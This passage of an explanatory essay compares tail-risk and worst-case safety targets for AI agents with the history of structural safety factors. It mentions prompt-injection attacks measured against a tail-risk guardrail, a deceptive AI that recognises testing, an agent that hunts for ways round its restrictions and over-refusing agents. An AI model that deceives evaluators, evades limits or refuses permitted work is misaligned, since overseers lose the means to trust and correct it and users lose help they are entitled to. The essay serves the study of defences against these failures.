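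In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025, presented in 2024), Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues trained a model on low-scoring responses. They started with a model that had already learned from positive examples and at first used every response in each batch, then gradually dropped the best-scoring ones until only the worst fraction remained. They did this gradually because a model also needs examples of success to learn from.

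They tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, both already old by then. The models had to finish film reviews positively or continue toxic comments without toxicity. The risk-averse versions scored better than ordinary RLHF overall, with the clearest gains on the riskiest prompts. One prompt called a film's plot stupid and broke off at "The acting". Ordinary RLHF produced a continuation that scored −1.50. The risk-averse model continued "was fantastic and I loved", which scored +0.69. This counts as a large improvement because the scorer measures sentiment, but the resulting review is less coherent.

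Liu and colleagues replaced the sorting with the formula used in the proof above, c + E[max(L − c, 0)]/q, which Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000. Raising c by £1 adds £1 to the first term and takes about P(L > c)/q pounds off the second. These effects balance when P(L > c) = q, so the c that minimises the formula is the quantile, and the minimum is the average loss in the tail. A training algorithm can therefore adjust c and the model together, without first identifying the responses in the tail. In most of the team's comparisons at a fixed fraction, this worked better than sorting.

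Their main contribution is a single model with an adjustable fraction. The user enters a setting such as "worst 20%", and a small added network changes some of the model's parameters to match. This network increases the parameter count by about 1%. The team trained the model at five settings from 10% to 90% and tested it at four settings in between. The main results come from Pythia-70M, a very small model, with further tests on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

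The following scores come from Pythia-70M on a harm-avoidance task and the film-review task. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | Harm avoidance, worst 20% | Harm avoidance, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Sorting, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Sorting, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
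| Adjustable fraction | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on the worst 90% of reviews is close to training on the average. Compared with the untrained model, it raised the broad score from 0.57 to 0.89 but lowered the score for the worst 20% from 0.52 to 0.29. Advocates of tail targets worry about this outcome. The evidence is noisy, since the fine-tuned models' review scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs.

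### Limiting the tail of a whole workflow

Many systems pass a task through several agents in turn. Shabadi and Alur represent the options as a graph in which each connection is an agent and each route from start to finish is a way to complete the task. For instance, a drone might reach its target through either of two rooms, with different control agents for each leg. They aim to find the route whose largest loss has the lowest quantile or CVaR.

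Checking every route quickly becomes impractical, so their algorithm divides up the allowed probability of failure. If a route may exceed a loss t on at most 10% of runs, it is enough that its agents' separate probabilities of exceeding t add up to 10%:

$$Q_{1-q}\big(\max_i L_i\big)\le\max_i Q_{1-q_i}(L_i)\quad\text{when}\quad\sum_i q_i=q$$

The algorithm tries different divisions in small steps, extending the best partial routes by one agent at a time. In one simulated building with eight agents on a route, it gave the riskiest agent 2.3% of the 10% and another agent none.

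In simulations of navigation, robot manipulation and box-carrying, the algorithm found the same best route as an exhaustive search. Its tail estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the intended quantile and stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 between agents' losses. At full correlation the estimates were no longer reliable, because adding the probabilities counts the same failure several times and overstates the risk.

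These were game-like environments where the researchers could run each agent 10,000 times. Even with that many runs, the theoretical guarantee has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points for a graph with nine points, 100 steps in the division and 95% confidence. Reducing the margin to 1 percentage point would take about seven million runs.

Pan and colleagues apply a tail limit while a language-model agent is working. Before each step, their system samples several possible outcomes, scores how harmful each would be and takes a weighted average of the worst ones. It compares the result with what remains of a harm budget for the whole workflow, which earlier risky steps reduce. If a step would exceed the budget, the system goes back and tries a different action, and after several failed attempts it stops with a safe default reply.

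They tested this against attackers who insert malicious instructions into the agent's prompt. Across four models, the average attack success rate fell from 77% to 45%. When they replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 78% of the time instead of 48%.

That comparison probably overstates the advantage of the tail measure. An average is never higher than the tail average of the same samples, so more steps pass a check that uses the average with the same budget. A looser check should also have let the agents finish more ordinary tasks, but they finished fewer, with GPT-4o's success rate without an attack falling from 79.5% to 72.25%.

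### Choosing the fraction, and what caution costs

The most common complaint about CVaR is that nobody knows which fraction to use. Liu and colleagues call this "a nontrivial calibration problem" and leave it unsolved. They found no generally accepted procedure in any field that uses CVaR. Practitioners follow a regulation or compare several values, and energy researchers often use fractions between 1% and 10%. The Basel committee justified its figure of 2.5% by its closeness to the old rule, which doesn't explain why the old rule was right.

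Using the mean or the maximum instead doesn't avoid the choice of fraction, however, because they are the two extremes of CVaR. An operator can also set limits at several fractions, or base the fraction on the size of the deployment. A firm with 100,000 invoices a year could use 1 in 100,000, or about one invoice a year. At that fraction, the CVaR is £10 for agent A, £2,000 for B and £500 for C.

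However, small fractions leave very little data. In a batch of 200 training responses, the worst 1% is two responses. Tests have the same problem, and extrapolating from less severe results is unreliable. Schwarzer and Niekum found that an existing forecasting method underestimated the worst case for all eleven language models they tested on toxic prompts. Operators can get steadier estimates by using a larger fraction, as the banks did, but the measure is then less sensitive to the rarest failures.

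Caution can also make an agent less useful. An agent that refuses every task has a CVaR of zero, and Abhishek and colleagues warn that some of their low risk scores may reflect refusals. Pan and colleagues found that a smaller budget blocked more harmless steps, while a larger one let more attacks through. They chose a budget of about 20 on their own harm scale and defined the tail as the worst 5% of outcomes.

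At those settings, limiting the tail can reduce usefulness only slightly, at least where the system can recognise the dangerous steps. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under attack, the system cut successful attacks on GPT-5.2 from 6.8% to 1.4%, while usefulness fell only from 76.9% to 76.4%. Another defence, Sentinel, cut successful attacks to 4.4% but reduced usefulness to 14.6%.

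Users who can adjust the fraction can weaken the protection by choosing a larger one. Liu and colleagues recommend that operators in areas such as medicine restrict users to a tested range and log their choices.

Most of the AI experiments concern the worst 5% or more of outcomes, but the failures that worry people most are much rarer. Agent C loses £50,000 once in 10 million tasks, yet the CVaR of its worst 5% is only 10p.

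## The case for worst-case guarantees

A tail target still permits some failures. For agent C, the chance of at least one £50,000 loss is 63% over 10 million tasks and above 99.99% over 100 million. A firm that can absorb the loss may accept this risk. The argument for a worst-case target begins with losses that nobody can absorb or undo.

In 2018 Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend, argued that good average performance on training data isn't enough for powerful systems, because a failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. He wanted developers to rule out unacceptably bad failures, including unlikely ones and those on unfamiliar inputs.

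A training average can miss a catastrophe because a rare failure may never come up in training, just as it may never come up in a test. Deployment may also differ from training. Let p(x) be the probability of case x in training and d(x) its probability in deployment. If d(x) is never more than k times p(x), and losses are never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_d[L]=\sum_x d(x)L(x)\;\le\; k\sum_x p(x)L(x)=k\,\mathbb{E}_p[L]$$

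If one type of invoice is a thousand times as common in deployment as in training, the mean loss in deployment could be up to a thousand times the training average. If deployment includes a case that never occurs in training, the training average puts no limit on the mean loss in deployment.

Christiano cared most about malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and less about ordinary incompetence. His goal was a system that never produces an output a more capable overseer would recognise as catastrophic.

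He doubted that testing alone could achieve this. Suppose finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. Searching a thousand times longer then finds only about ten more failures, and many that the search missed will eventually occur in the real world. He also discussed proving that no bad input exists and inspecting what a model is computing, but thought both were hard. He saw the difficulty of worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons why aligning AI built with known methods might be impossible.

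### Reasons to assume the worst

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes six reasons for assuming the worst case. People often confuse these reasons, although each calls for a different reply to the objection that a scenario is far-fetched.

The reason most relevant to deployed agents is that someone may be working against the system. Schwarzer and Niekum imagined a model that was likely to comply with one harmful prompt in 100 million. An attacker who finds that prompt can send it every time, so its frequency in ordinary use is no longer a good guide to the risk. Arguing that the prompt is very unusual doesn't help either, because the attacker is looking for unusual prompts. The operator has to show that there is no attacker, that the bad prompt doesn't exist, or that it is too hard to find. The same reasoning applies if the agent itself is looking for ways around its restrictions.

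Worst-case guarantees are also more general. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. That is usually false, but they assume it because a method that works under that assumption also works under milder ones. A guarantee of this kind suits a developer who sells one agent to thousands of firms without knowing how each will use it.

Small risks can also add up. If an agent has 100 independent ways to fail disastrously, each with a probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.5%. This is a good reason to address many unlikely hazards, though it doesn't require a guarantee against each one.

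The other reasons have less to do with setting a target for a deployed agent. One is that training may produce a dangerous system because most of the systems it could produce are dangerous. This is a concern about probability, because training doesn't search for dangerous systems and the risk depends on how common they are. Another is that researchers who think disaster is unlikely may still study unusually bad scenarios because their work makes the most difference there, but that is a choice of research topic. Finally, people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, which justifies adding a margin to an estimated probability rather than ignoring it.

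### Choosing the set of cases

A worst-case guarantee covers a stated set of cases, and adding cases can only raise the maximum loss:

$$S\subseteq S'\quad\Rightarrow\quad \sup_{x\in S}L(x)\;\le\;\sup_{x\in S'}L(x)$$

Suppose a firm receives invoices for up to £50,000 and wants to lose no more than £5,000 on any task. It could let an agent pay any invoice, or let it pay only invoices of up to £5,000 and send larger ones to a manager. It could also pay nothing, which would cost up to £8,000 when a supplier withholds an urgent delivery.

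| Cases in the set | Agent pays anything | Agent pays up to £5,000 alone | Firm pays nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest billing errors of up to £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | £8,000 |
| The above, plus forged invoices that fool the agent | £50,000 | £5,000 | £8,000 |
| The above, plus forged invoices that fool the manager | £50,000 | £50,000 | £8,000 |

Two designs meet the limit for honest errors, one still meets it when forgeries can fool the agent, and none meets it when they can also fool the manager. A firm that chose the smallest maximum in the last row would stop paying its suppliers. To keep the £5,000 limit, the firm has to add another check or justify leaving a deceived manager out of the set. Engineers who design a dam for a maximum flood make a similar judgement.

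The worst-case loss also depends on the period it covers. Under the £5,000 cap, a forger who sends 100 invoices could take £500,000, so the firm needs a daily cap on total payments as well.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general framework for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees. It argues that testing can't provide these, because testers may miss serious failures and a deceptive system may recognise when it is being tested. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day.

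The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model and produces evidence that others can audit.

For the invoice agent, the world model might describe the bank's payment system and what each command does. The specification might be that no more than £5,000 leaves the account without a manager's approval. The verifier might be a program that checks a proof that this limit holds for every possible command. The proof needn't cover how the language model reads invoices, because it can be about a small program that sits between the model and the bank. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly point out that engineers can formally define safety for a whole self-driving car even if they can't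 define what it means to recognise every object correctly.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | 0: no explicit model | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
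| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | 10: as level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. At level 8, the verifier can search for a limited time, with a known amount left uncovered. At level 9, it gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, which is guaranteed to be correct if the world model is correct. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case where that bound is zero. A "guaranteed safe" system may therefore have a proven chance constraint, which still allows some failures. The framework also accepts estimates that are guaranteed only to converge to a correct bound as computing time grows.

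Even a proof of zero failures becomes a probability once the world model itself could be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues put the chance that the guarantee holds in reality at

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

or more. With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and 1,000 steps, that is about 90%.

In early 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, published a plan for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable "gatekeepers", which would check the AI's outputs.

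ARIA later changed these aims. *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026 by the programme's director, Ammann, gives two reasons. AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

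The programme still aims to certify automated control systems, including ones that contain neural networks. But its main plan is now to have fleets of AI agents produce software and other products, along with proofs that these products are correct. That is more achievable than proving an agent safe in the open world, but it leaves more of the original problem unsolved. Ammann also expects that people will need to concentrate on checking the specifications and assumptions as machines take over the proofs.

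### What the software proofs cover

Formal verification of software has since advanced quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude, in collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

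The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether any crash it. It expressed the expected outcomes of 239 of these tests as theorems. Each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not cover them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and a small, separate program checked them. Claude also patched the bugs it found along the way.

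This is a full worst-case guarantee, but only for the set the theorem describes. The proofs assume a RISC-V processor, a program that runs one thread at a time with its libraries built in, a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Anthropic noted that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", which are other processor types. The proofs also don't rule out other kinds of bug in the libraries.

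Moving a proof to a common processor takes a lot of work. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete run of one Linux program on x86. Even a routine that compares two pieces of text has 316 instructions in the version Leip's team analysed, compared with 14 in a simple RISC-V version. The theorem assumes one specific processor, a system that doesn't refuse requests for memory and no outside interference, and it allows the program to crash while starting up.

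In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal, including that stealing a user's current keys doesn't expose earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which a computer checked. The result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, and an error in those could make a valid proof irrelevant.

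These theorems concern ordinary programs, so they can limit what a language model is able to do but not what it will try to do. If an agent can move money only through a payment program with a proven £5,000 cap, the cap holds whatever the model outputs, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

### When the world model is wrong

Attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical hardware, which the proofs didn't model. For example, repeatedly reading some memory cells can change the contents of neighbouring cells, even if the software is correct. People are much harder to model than memory chips, so one objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can build an accurate enough world model for an agent that deals with customers, markets or other agents.

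Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions that could be wrong. With an explicit model, others can at least examine those assumptions. To avoid predicting human behaviour, they would have the model allow a person any behaviour within a stated set, and require the specification to hold for all of it. However, the verifier then has the problem of the deceived manager. The set may be too small to include the dangerous behaviour, or so large that every design fails.

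They also argue that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, this would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the attacker might choose. People might also be unable to inspect the AI system's world model.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to handle uncertainty about the model. It considers a set of theories of the world and assumes that one is correct, though nobody knows which. If an action is acceptably safe under the most pessimistic theory, it is also acceptably safe under the correct one. But a large set will usually include a theory under which no action is acceptably safe, so the method drops theories that fit the data badly.

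It ranks the theories by their probability given the data so far. It then keeps a theory only if that probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the likelier ones. Let P₀ be the probability that the system gave the true theory before seeing any data. If α is less than δP₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\;\le\;\max_{i\,\in\,\text{kept theories}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

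The proof relies on the true theory having generated the data. The true theory's probability can fall by bad luck, but with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls below δP₀. In that case the method keeps the true theory, because δP₀ is more than α and the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1. The highest harm estimate among the kept theories is then at least as high as the true theory's.

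Suppose three theories started out equally likely and now have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. Under these theories, the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1%, 2% and 60%, respectively. The probability-weighted average chance of harm is 0.87%. For 95% confidence, α can be 1.6%, which excludes the least likely theory and gives an upper limit of 2%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.33%, which keeps all three theories and raises the limit to 60%.

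The result takes the worst case over plausible theories, but each theory still gives only a probability of harm. It also fails if the true theory isn't among those the system considers. Real systems would have to approximate the calculation with machine learning, and Bengio and colleagues ask how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the approximation.

### Harms nobody has written down

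A correct proof is of little use if the specification is wrong. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark that tests whether AI can write programs with proofs of correctness, and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to formalise than CLEVER's programming exercises, because it depends on what happens after someone follows the advice and people disagree about what counts as harm.

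Developers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a system that optimises hard for the substitute may satisfy it and still cause the harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is a serious difficulty, but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. They say AI could help by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. They also suggest starting with narrow rules that are easier to state, such as requiring that DNA synthesisers provably can't make certain pathogens.

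A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in the mid-2010s, gives a guarantee without requiring a definition of harm. It needs a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the actions an experienced clerk might take on an invoice. It ranks those actions by estimated usefulness, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random, in proportion to how often the clerk would choose it.

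Let γ(a) be the probability that the clerk takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under γ, so the quantilizer divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get zero. (If an action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer counts only part of its probability.) Therefore π(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action, and for any cost function c that is never negative,

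$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]=\sum_a\pi(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a\gamma(a)\,c(a)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}$$

This is the earlier inequality for training and deployment, with k = 1/q. If the clerk's actions cause £0.20 of harm per invoice on average, a quantilizer that uses the top 1% causes at most £20 per invoice on average. Nobody has to list the possible harms, because the inequality holds for every non-negative cost function, including one chosen by an adversary. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated usefulness has no such limit, since it might choose something the clerk would do once in a billion invoices.

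The guarantee limits the mean, so a single action can still be disastrous. It also depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If a language model supplies that distribution by imitating clerks, the distribution will include the model's own rare failures. Long tasks weaken the limit further. An agent that separately picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps could make a harmful sequence 10 billion times as likely as it was for the clerk. Applying the method once to complete plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution of complete plans.

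### The cost in usefulness

Bengio and colleagues tested their method on a simple game with ten possible actions and up to 25 turns. The agent earned rewards, but any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. Before each turn, a guardrail blocked actions whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was too high.

When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so few games exploded but the agent earned little reward. When α was close to one, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and games often exploded. Intermediate settings performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories. But the agent started with 1,024 equally likely reward patterns, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 1 in 20,000, and the theorem guarantees nothing when α is above 1 in 1,024. Bengio and colleagues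 list how to limit this overcaution as an open problem.

Worst-case targets can also be expensive because they don't depend on how likely a loss is. Agent C causes £500 of expected harm a year at 100,000 invoices. A £10,000-a-year safeguard that cut its maximum loss from £50,000 to £5,000 would fail Hand's test, but a £5,000 worst-case target would require it. A defender of the target can reply that the £500 estimate holds only if failures stay random. An attacker who learned to trigger the failure once a month could cost the firm £600,000 a year, far more than the safeguard.

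Operators can make worst-case guarantees less demanding by limiting them to a few properties. Christiano thought verification was more promising for properties that a system can satisfy with room to spare. A payment cap may qualify if most invoices are small, since the agent can still pay those on its own. Guaranteeing that it never pays the wrong supplier would be harder, because the agent would have to read every invoice correctly, including forged ones.

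## How structural codes moved from one factor of safety to limit states

For about two centuries, structural engineers have decided what loads a structure should have to carry, then made it stronger than those loads require. An operator leaves a similar margin by capping an agent's payments well below what the firm could afford to lose. The engineers' method resembles a worst-case target because the loads in the building code are the stated set of cases, and the margin has to cover whatever the code leaves out.

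### How allowable-stress design works

For most of the twentieth century, engineers applied this margin through allowable-stress design. Stress is force per unit of area. At low stresses steel is elastic, so it springs back when the load comes off, but beyond its yield stress it stays bent. The designer works in three steps:

1. Take the loads from the code. They include the dead load, which is the weight of the building itself, and the live load, which is mainly people and furniture.
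2. Calculate the stresses that these loads cause, assuming that the structure stays elastic.
3. Check that the largest stress is no more than the failure stress divided by the factor of safety, F:

$$\sigma_{\max}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma_{\text{fail}}}{F}$$

*History of Steel Beam Design* (Galambos, 1977) starts with the American Institute of Steel Construction's first specification, from June 1923. The specification allowed a bending stress of 18 ksi (thousand pounds per square inch) in steel that yielded at 33 ksi, so the factor of safety F was 33/18, or about 1.83.

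Suppose a 20-foot beam rests on a support at each end and carries 1,000 pounds per foot. The bending moment is greatest in the middle, at 1,000 × 20²/8 = 50,000 pound-feet, or 600,000 pound-inches. Dividing this by the allowable stress of 18,000 pounds per square inch gives the section modulus the beam needs, 33.3 cubic inches. The section modulus measures how well the shape of a beam's cross-section resists bending. The designer picks a beam with at least that section modulus from a table, without calculating any probabilities.

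The margin against collapse can be larger than the factor of 1.83, because when the most stressed part of a beam yields, neighbouring parts take on more of the load. A beam in Galambos's *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981) can resist 13% more bending than the amount at which it first yields. Under the 1923 rule, such a beam would collapse at about 2.1 times its permitted load, provided it didn't buckle first.

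### Who chose the factors

Early engineers relied heavily on tests. For the Menai suspension bridge in Wales, which opened in 1826, Thomas Telford used iron that broke at 27 tons per square inch and planned to load it to about 5.4 tons per square inch, a factor of safety of five. His team pulled each bar to about 11 tons per square inch and struck it with a hammer while it was under tension, looking for signs of fracture.

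*The Nature of Structural Design and Safety* (Blockley, 1980) describes how uncertain engineers were about a general rule. In 1849, two years after an iron railway bridge over the River Dee collapsed, a public inquiry asked Isambard Kingdom Brunel, Robert Stephenson and others what multiple of its greatest load a girder should be able to bear. Their answers ranged from 3 to 7, and the commissioners chose 6. The Board of Trade later limited the stress in wrought-iron bridges to 5 tons per square inch. When the engineer William Fairbairn asked for the reason, the Board only restated the rule.

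By the 1920s, committees were making these decisions. The committee for CSA Group's *Steel Structures for Buildings* (1924), a Canadian standard, included architects, consulting engineers, government departments and companies that made or inspected steelwork. It recommended no drastic changes to existing practice. It accepted that a building might occasionally carry more than the recommended live load and expected the factor of safety to cover the excess, so one number had to allow for both weak steel and heavy loads.

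A factor of safety of 5/3 keeps stresses below 60% of yield. Bruce Ellingwood, who later led the reform of American load rules, writes in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design* that this factor was a value judgement based on past experience, and that nobody knew what risk of failure it implied.

### Why the factors fell

Galambos's figures for steel beams show an uneven decline:

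| Rule | Yield stress, ksi | Allowed stress, ksi | Factor of safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Du Bois, 1890 | 28.6 | 14.3 | 2.00 |
| Ketchum, 1918 | 27.5 | 16 | 1.72 |
| US specification, 1923 | 33 | 18 | 1.83 |
| US specification, 1936 | 33 | 20 | 1.65 |
| US specification, 1963 | 36 | 21.7 | 1.67 |

By 1936, after 13 more years of experience, engineers thought the 1923 factor was too high, but they still had no estimate of the risk. Ellingwood links the longer-term decline in the factor to the introduction of formal structural calculations, which gave designers more confidence in the stresses they calculated. Lower factors also saved steel, though better design saved more. In Galambos's worked example, a beam in 1976 needed about half the steel of its 1923 equivalent, while the change in the factor alone would account for only about a tenth.

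Soviet engineers reduced safety margins further. Vedyakov and Pyatikrestovsky (2018), in *The History of the Establishment of Structural Design Standards*, report that between 1908 and 1934 the allowed stress in reinforcing steel rose by more than half, while the ratio of concrete's strength to its allowed stress fell from 6 to 2.5. According to the theory of the time, many structures that were still standing should already have collapsed. During the Second World War the safety factor for steel structures reached 1.36.

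If a building is still standing, we know only that its safety margin was large enough for the loads it has carried so far. The engineer A. N. Beal compared cutting safety factors to tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff. Buildings may not carry their full design loads for many years, and by then engineers may have built thousands more to the same rule.

Even so, allowable-stress design had a good record. In *Load Factor Design of Steel Buildings* (1972), Galambos inferred from the lack of serious complaints that the American steel specification's risk of failure was at least acceptable. Ellingwood thinks the method works well when technology changes slowly and committees have time to learn from failures. Structural engineers depend on that experience more than most engineers do, because they can rarely build a prototype and test it to destruction.

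Blockley adds that the method is simple and errs on the safe side if the factors are suitable. But he warns against lowering a factor just because engineers have better ways to calculate stress. Part of the margin covers errors in the loads and the theory, which a more precise calculation may not reduce.

### What one factor cannot express

Engineers know a building's own weight (the dead load) much better than the weight of what people will put in it (the live load). In Galambos's 1981 figures, the standard deviation is about 10% of the mean for dead load, 25% for the largest live load in 50 years, and 13% for the strength of an ordinary steel beam.

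Suppose two beams both have a factor of safety of 2, meaning that each is on average twice as strong as its load, and that strengths and loads follow normal distributions. The beam that carries only dead load has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of failure, while the beam that carries only live load has about a 1 in 360 chance.

Theory also predicts beam strength better than column strength. Under draft American steel rules from 1981, designers multiplied the calculated strength by 0.85 for beams and 0.75 for columns. They multiplied dead loads by 1.2 and live loads by 1.6. For a beam whose load is four parts dead to one part live, this amounts to an overall factor of safety of about 1.5. For a column whose load is one part dead to four parts live, it is about 2.0. Using a single factor for both would waste steel in the beam or leave the column with too little margin.

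Opposing loads are even harder to handle with a single factor of safety. Suppose a wall presses down on its foundation with a force of 100 while the wind lifts it with a force of 80. The net force is 20 downwards, so a designer who checks only the resulting stress sees no need for anchors, whatever the factor of safety. Yet a wind force 30% above the specified value would lift the wall. The draft load rules therefore counted 90% of the weight and 130% of the wind, which leaves an upward force of 14 for anchors to resist.

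Structures can also fail without breaking. A floor may be strong enough and still sag too far or vibrate whenever someone crosses it. Engineers call each kind of failure a limit state, and Galambos divides limit states into collapse and loss of usefulness. Older codes included some rules on deflection and cracking, but Blockley complains that no common principle connected them to the rules on stress. Galambos points out that designers also used the same margin for members whose failure would bring down the whole structure and members whose failure would cause only local damage.

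### From one factor to several

Aircraft designers were among the first to treat these uncertainties statistically. In *Structural Safety* (1955), Pugsley recalls working on airworthiness statistics in 1939, well before the Comet airliner crashes made all aircraft designers concerned about failure probabilities. After the war, British and American professional bodies each set up a structural safety committee that included at least one member who had worked on aircraft.

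Alfred Freudenthal's papers of the 1950s supplied the theory. Let R be a structure's strength and Q the effect of the load, with probability densities $f_R$ and $f_Q$. The structure fails when Q exceeds R, so if the two are independent,

$$P_F=\int_0^\infty f_Q(q)\left[\int_0^q f_R(r)\,dr\right]dq$$

The inner integral is the chance that the strength is below a given load q, and the outer integral averages that chance over all possible loads. Freudenthal had therefore shown how to replace a margin of unknown reliability with a chance constraint on $P_F$. But engineers didn't have enough data to know the distributions of load and strength, especially at the extremes that matter most.

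In Britain, Pugsley made the more practical suggestion of using several factors, so that each could reflect a different uncertainty. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Report on Structural Safety* (1955) encouraged more rational methods of this kind but left the numbers to the code-writing committees.

The Soviet Union went from suggestions to national regulations. It was building on a huge scale and badly wanted to save material. From 1938, its engineers compared the load on reinforced concrete with the load at which it would actually fail, still using a single factor, which ranged from 1.5 to 2.4 depending on the loads and the type of failure. A commission set up in 1945 then split the factor into three. In simplified form, the new check was

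$$nQ\;\le\;m\,k\,R$$

where n allows for overload, k for variation in the material's strength and m for other working conditions. The commission also required designers to check three limit states separately: loss of strength, excessive deformation and cracking.

Politics helped the method spread. *Hungarian Experience in Structural Design Coding* (Szalai and Lenkei, 1992) recounts that Hungary adopted separate safety factors for concrete in December 1950, after the engineer I. Menyhárd overcame professional opposition by citing Soviet experience. In 1952 Soviet engineers were still debating their own draft. Opponents said it would confuse designers and damage the economy, and one professor wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Nikita Khrushchev, then the party secretary in Moscow, asked a university's scientific council for advice. At the council's meeting, A. A. Gvozdev, who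 had developed the method, pointed to two Hungarian students in the room and said that their country had used it for two years without difficulty.

The Soviet regulations followed in 1955. Two years without difficulty is very weak evidence about buildings that should last for decades, and each country had cited the other's example. By 1992, Szalai and Lenkei had much more evidence, and they judged that structures built under these codes had proved strong enough, although the codes required less safety than later European rules. That record somewhat overstates how well the codes themselves worked, because designers often added more margin than the codes required.

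American concrete engineers also adopted several factors. One practical reason to abandon elastic theory was that concrete doesn't behave elastically as it approaches failure. When researchers tested beams designed under that theory so that the steel and concrete would fail together, the steel always failed first. STRUCTURE magazine reports that the American Concrete Institute's 1963 code prompted a rapid move to strength design, and that the 1971 edition reduced elastic design to an "alternate method". In strength design, engineers multiplied each type of load by its own factor, reduced the calculated strength by another, and compared the two. The committees still chose these factors largely by intuition.

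In 1969 C. Allin Cornell proposed a structural code with an explicit basis in probability. He was one of several researchers who developed a way to derive the factors without knowing the full distributions. It needs only the means μ and standard deviations σ of strength and load, which give a reliability index:

$$\beta=\frac{\mu_R-\mu_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2+\sigma_Q^2}}$$

The two beams with a factor of safety of 2 have different values of β, 3.6 for the one with dead load and 2.8 for the one with live load. A committee can also work in reverse, choosing a value of β and then finding load and resistance factors that produce a value close to it.

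Canada's steel code of 1974 was the first for steel structures to take this approach, according to Galambos. The preface to the metric edition of CSA Group's *Steel Structures for Buildings* explains that the new factors were calibrated against the country's 1969 allowable-stress standard. The aim was to make safety more uniform across different structures, using the old rules as a guide to how much safety was enough. *Limit States Design of Steel Structures in Canada* (1984) reports weight savings of up to 10% or more. Some of the steel saved had probably been in members that the single factor had made stronger than necessary.

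### The disasters of 1969 to 1978

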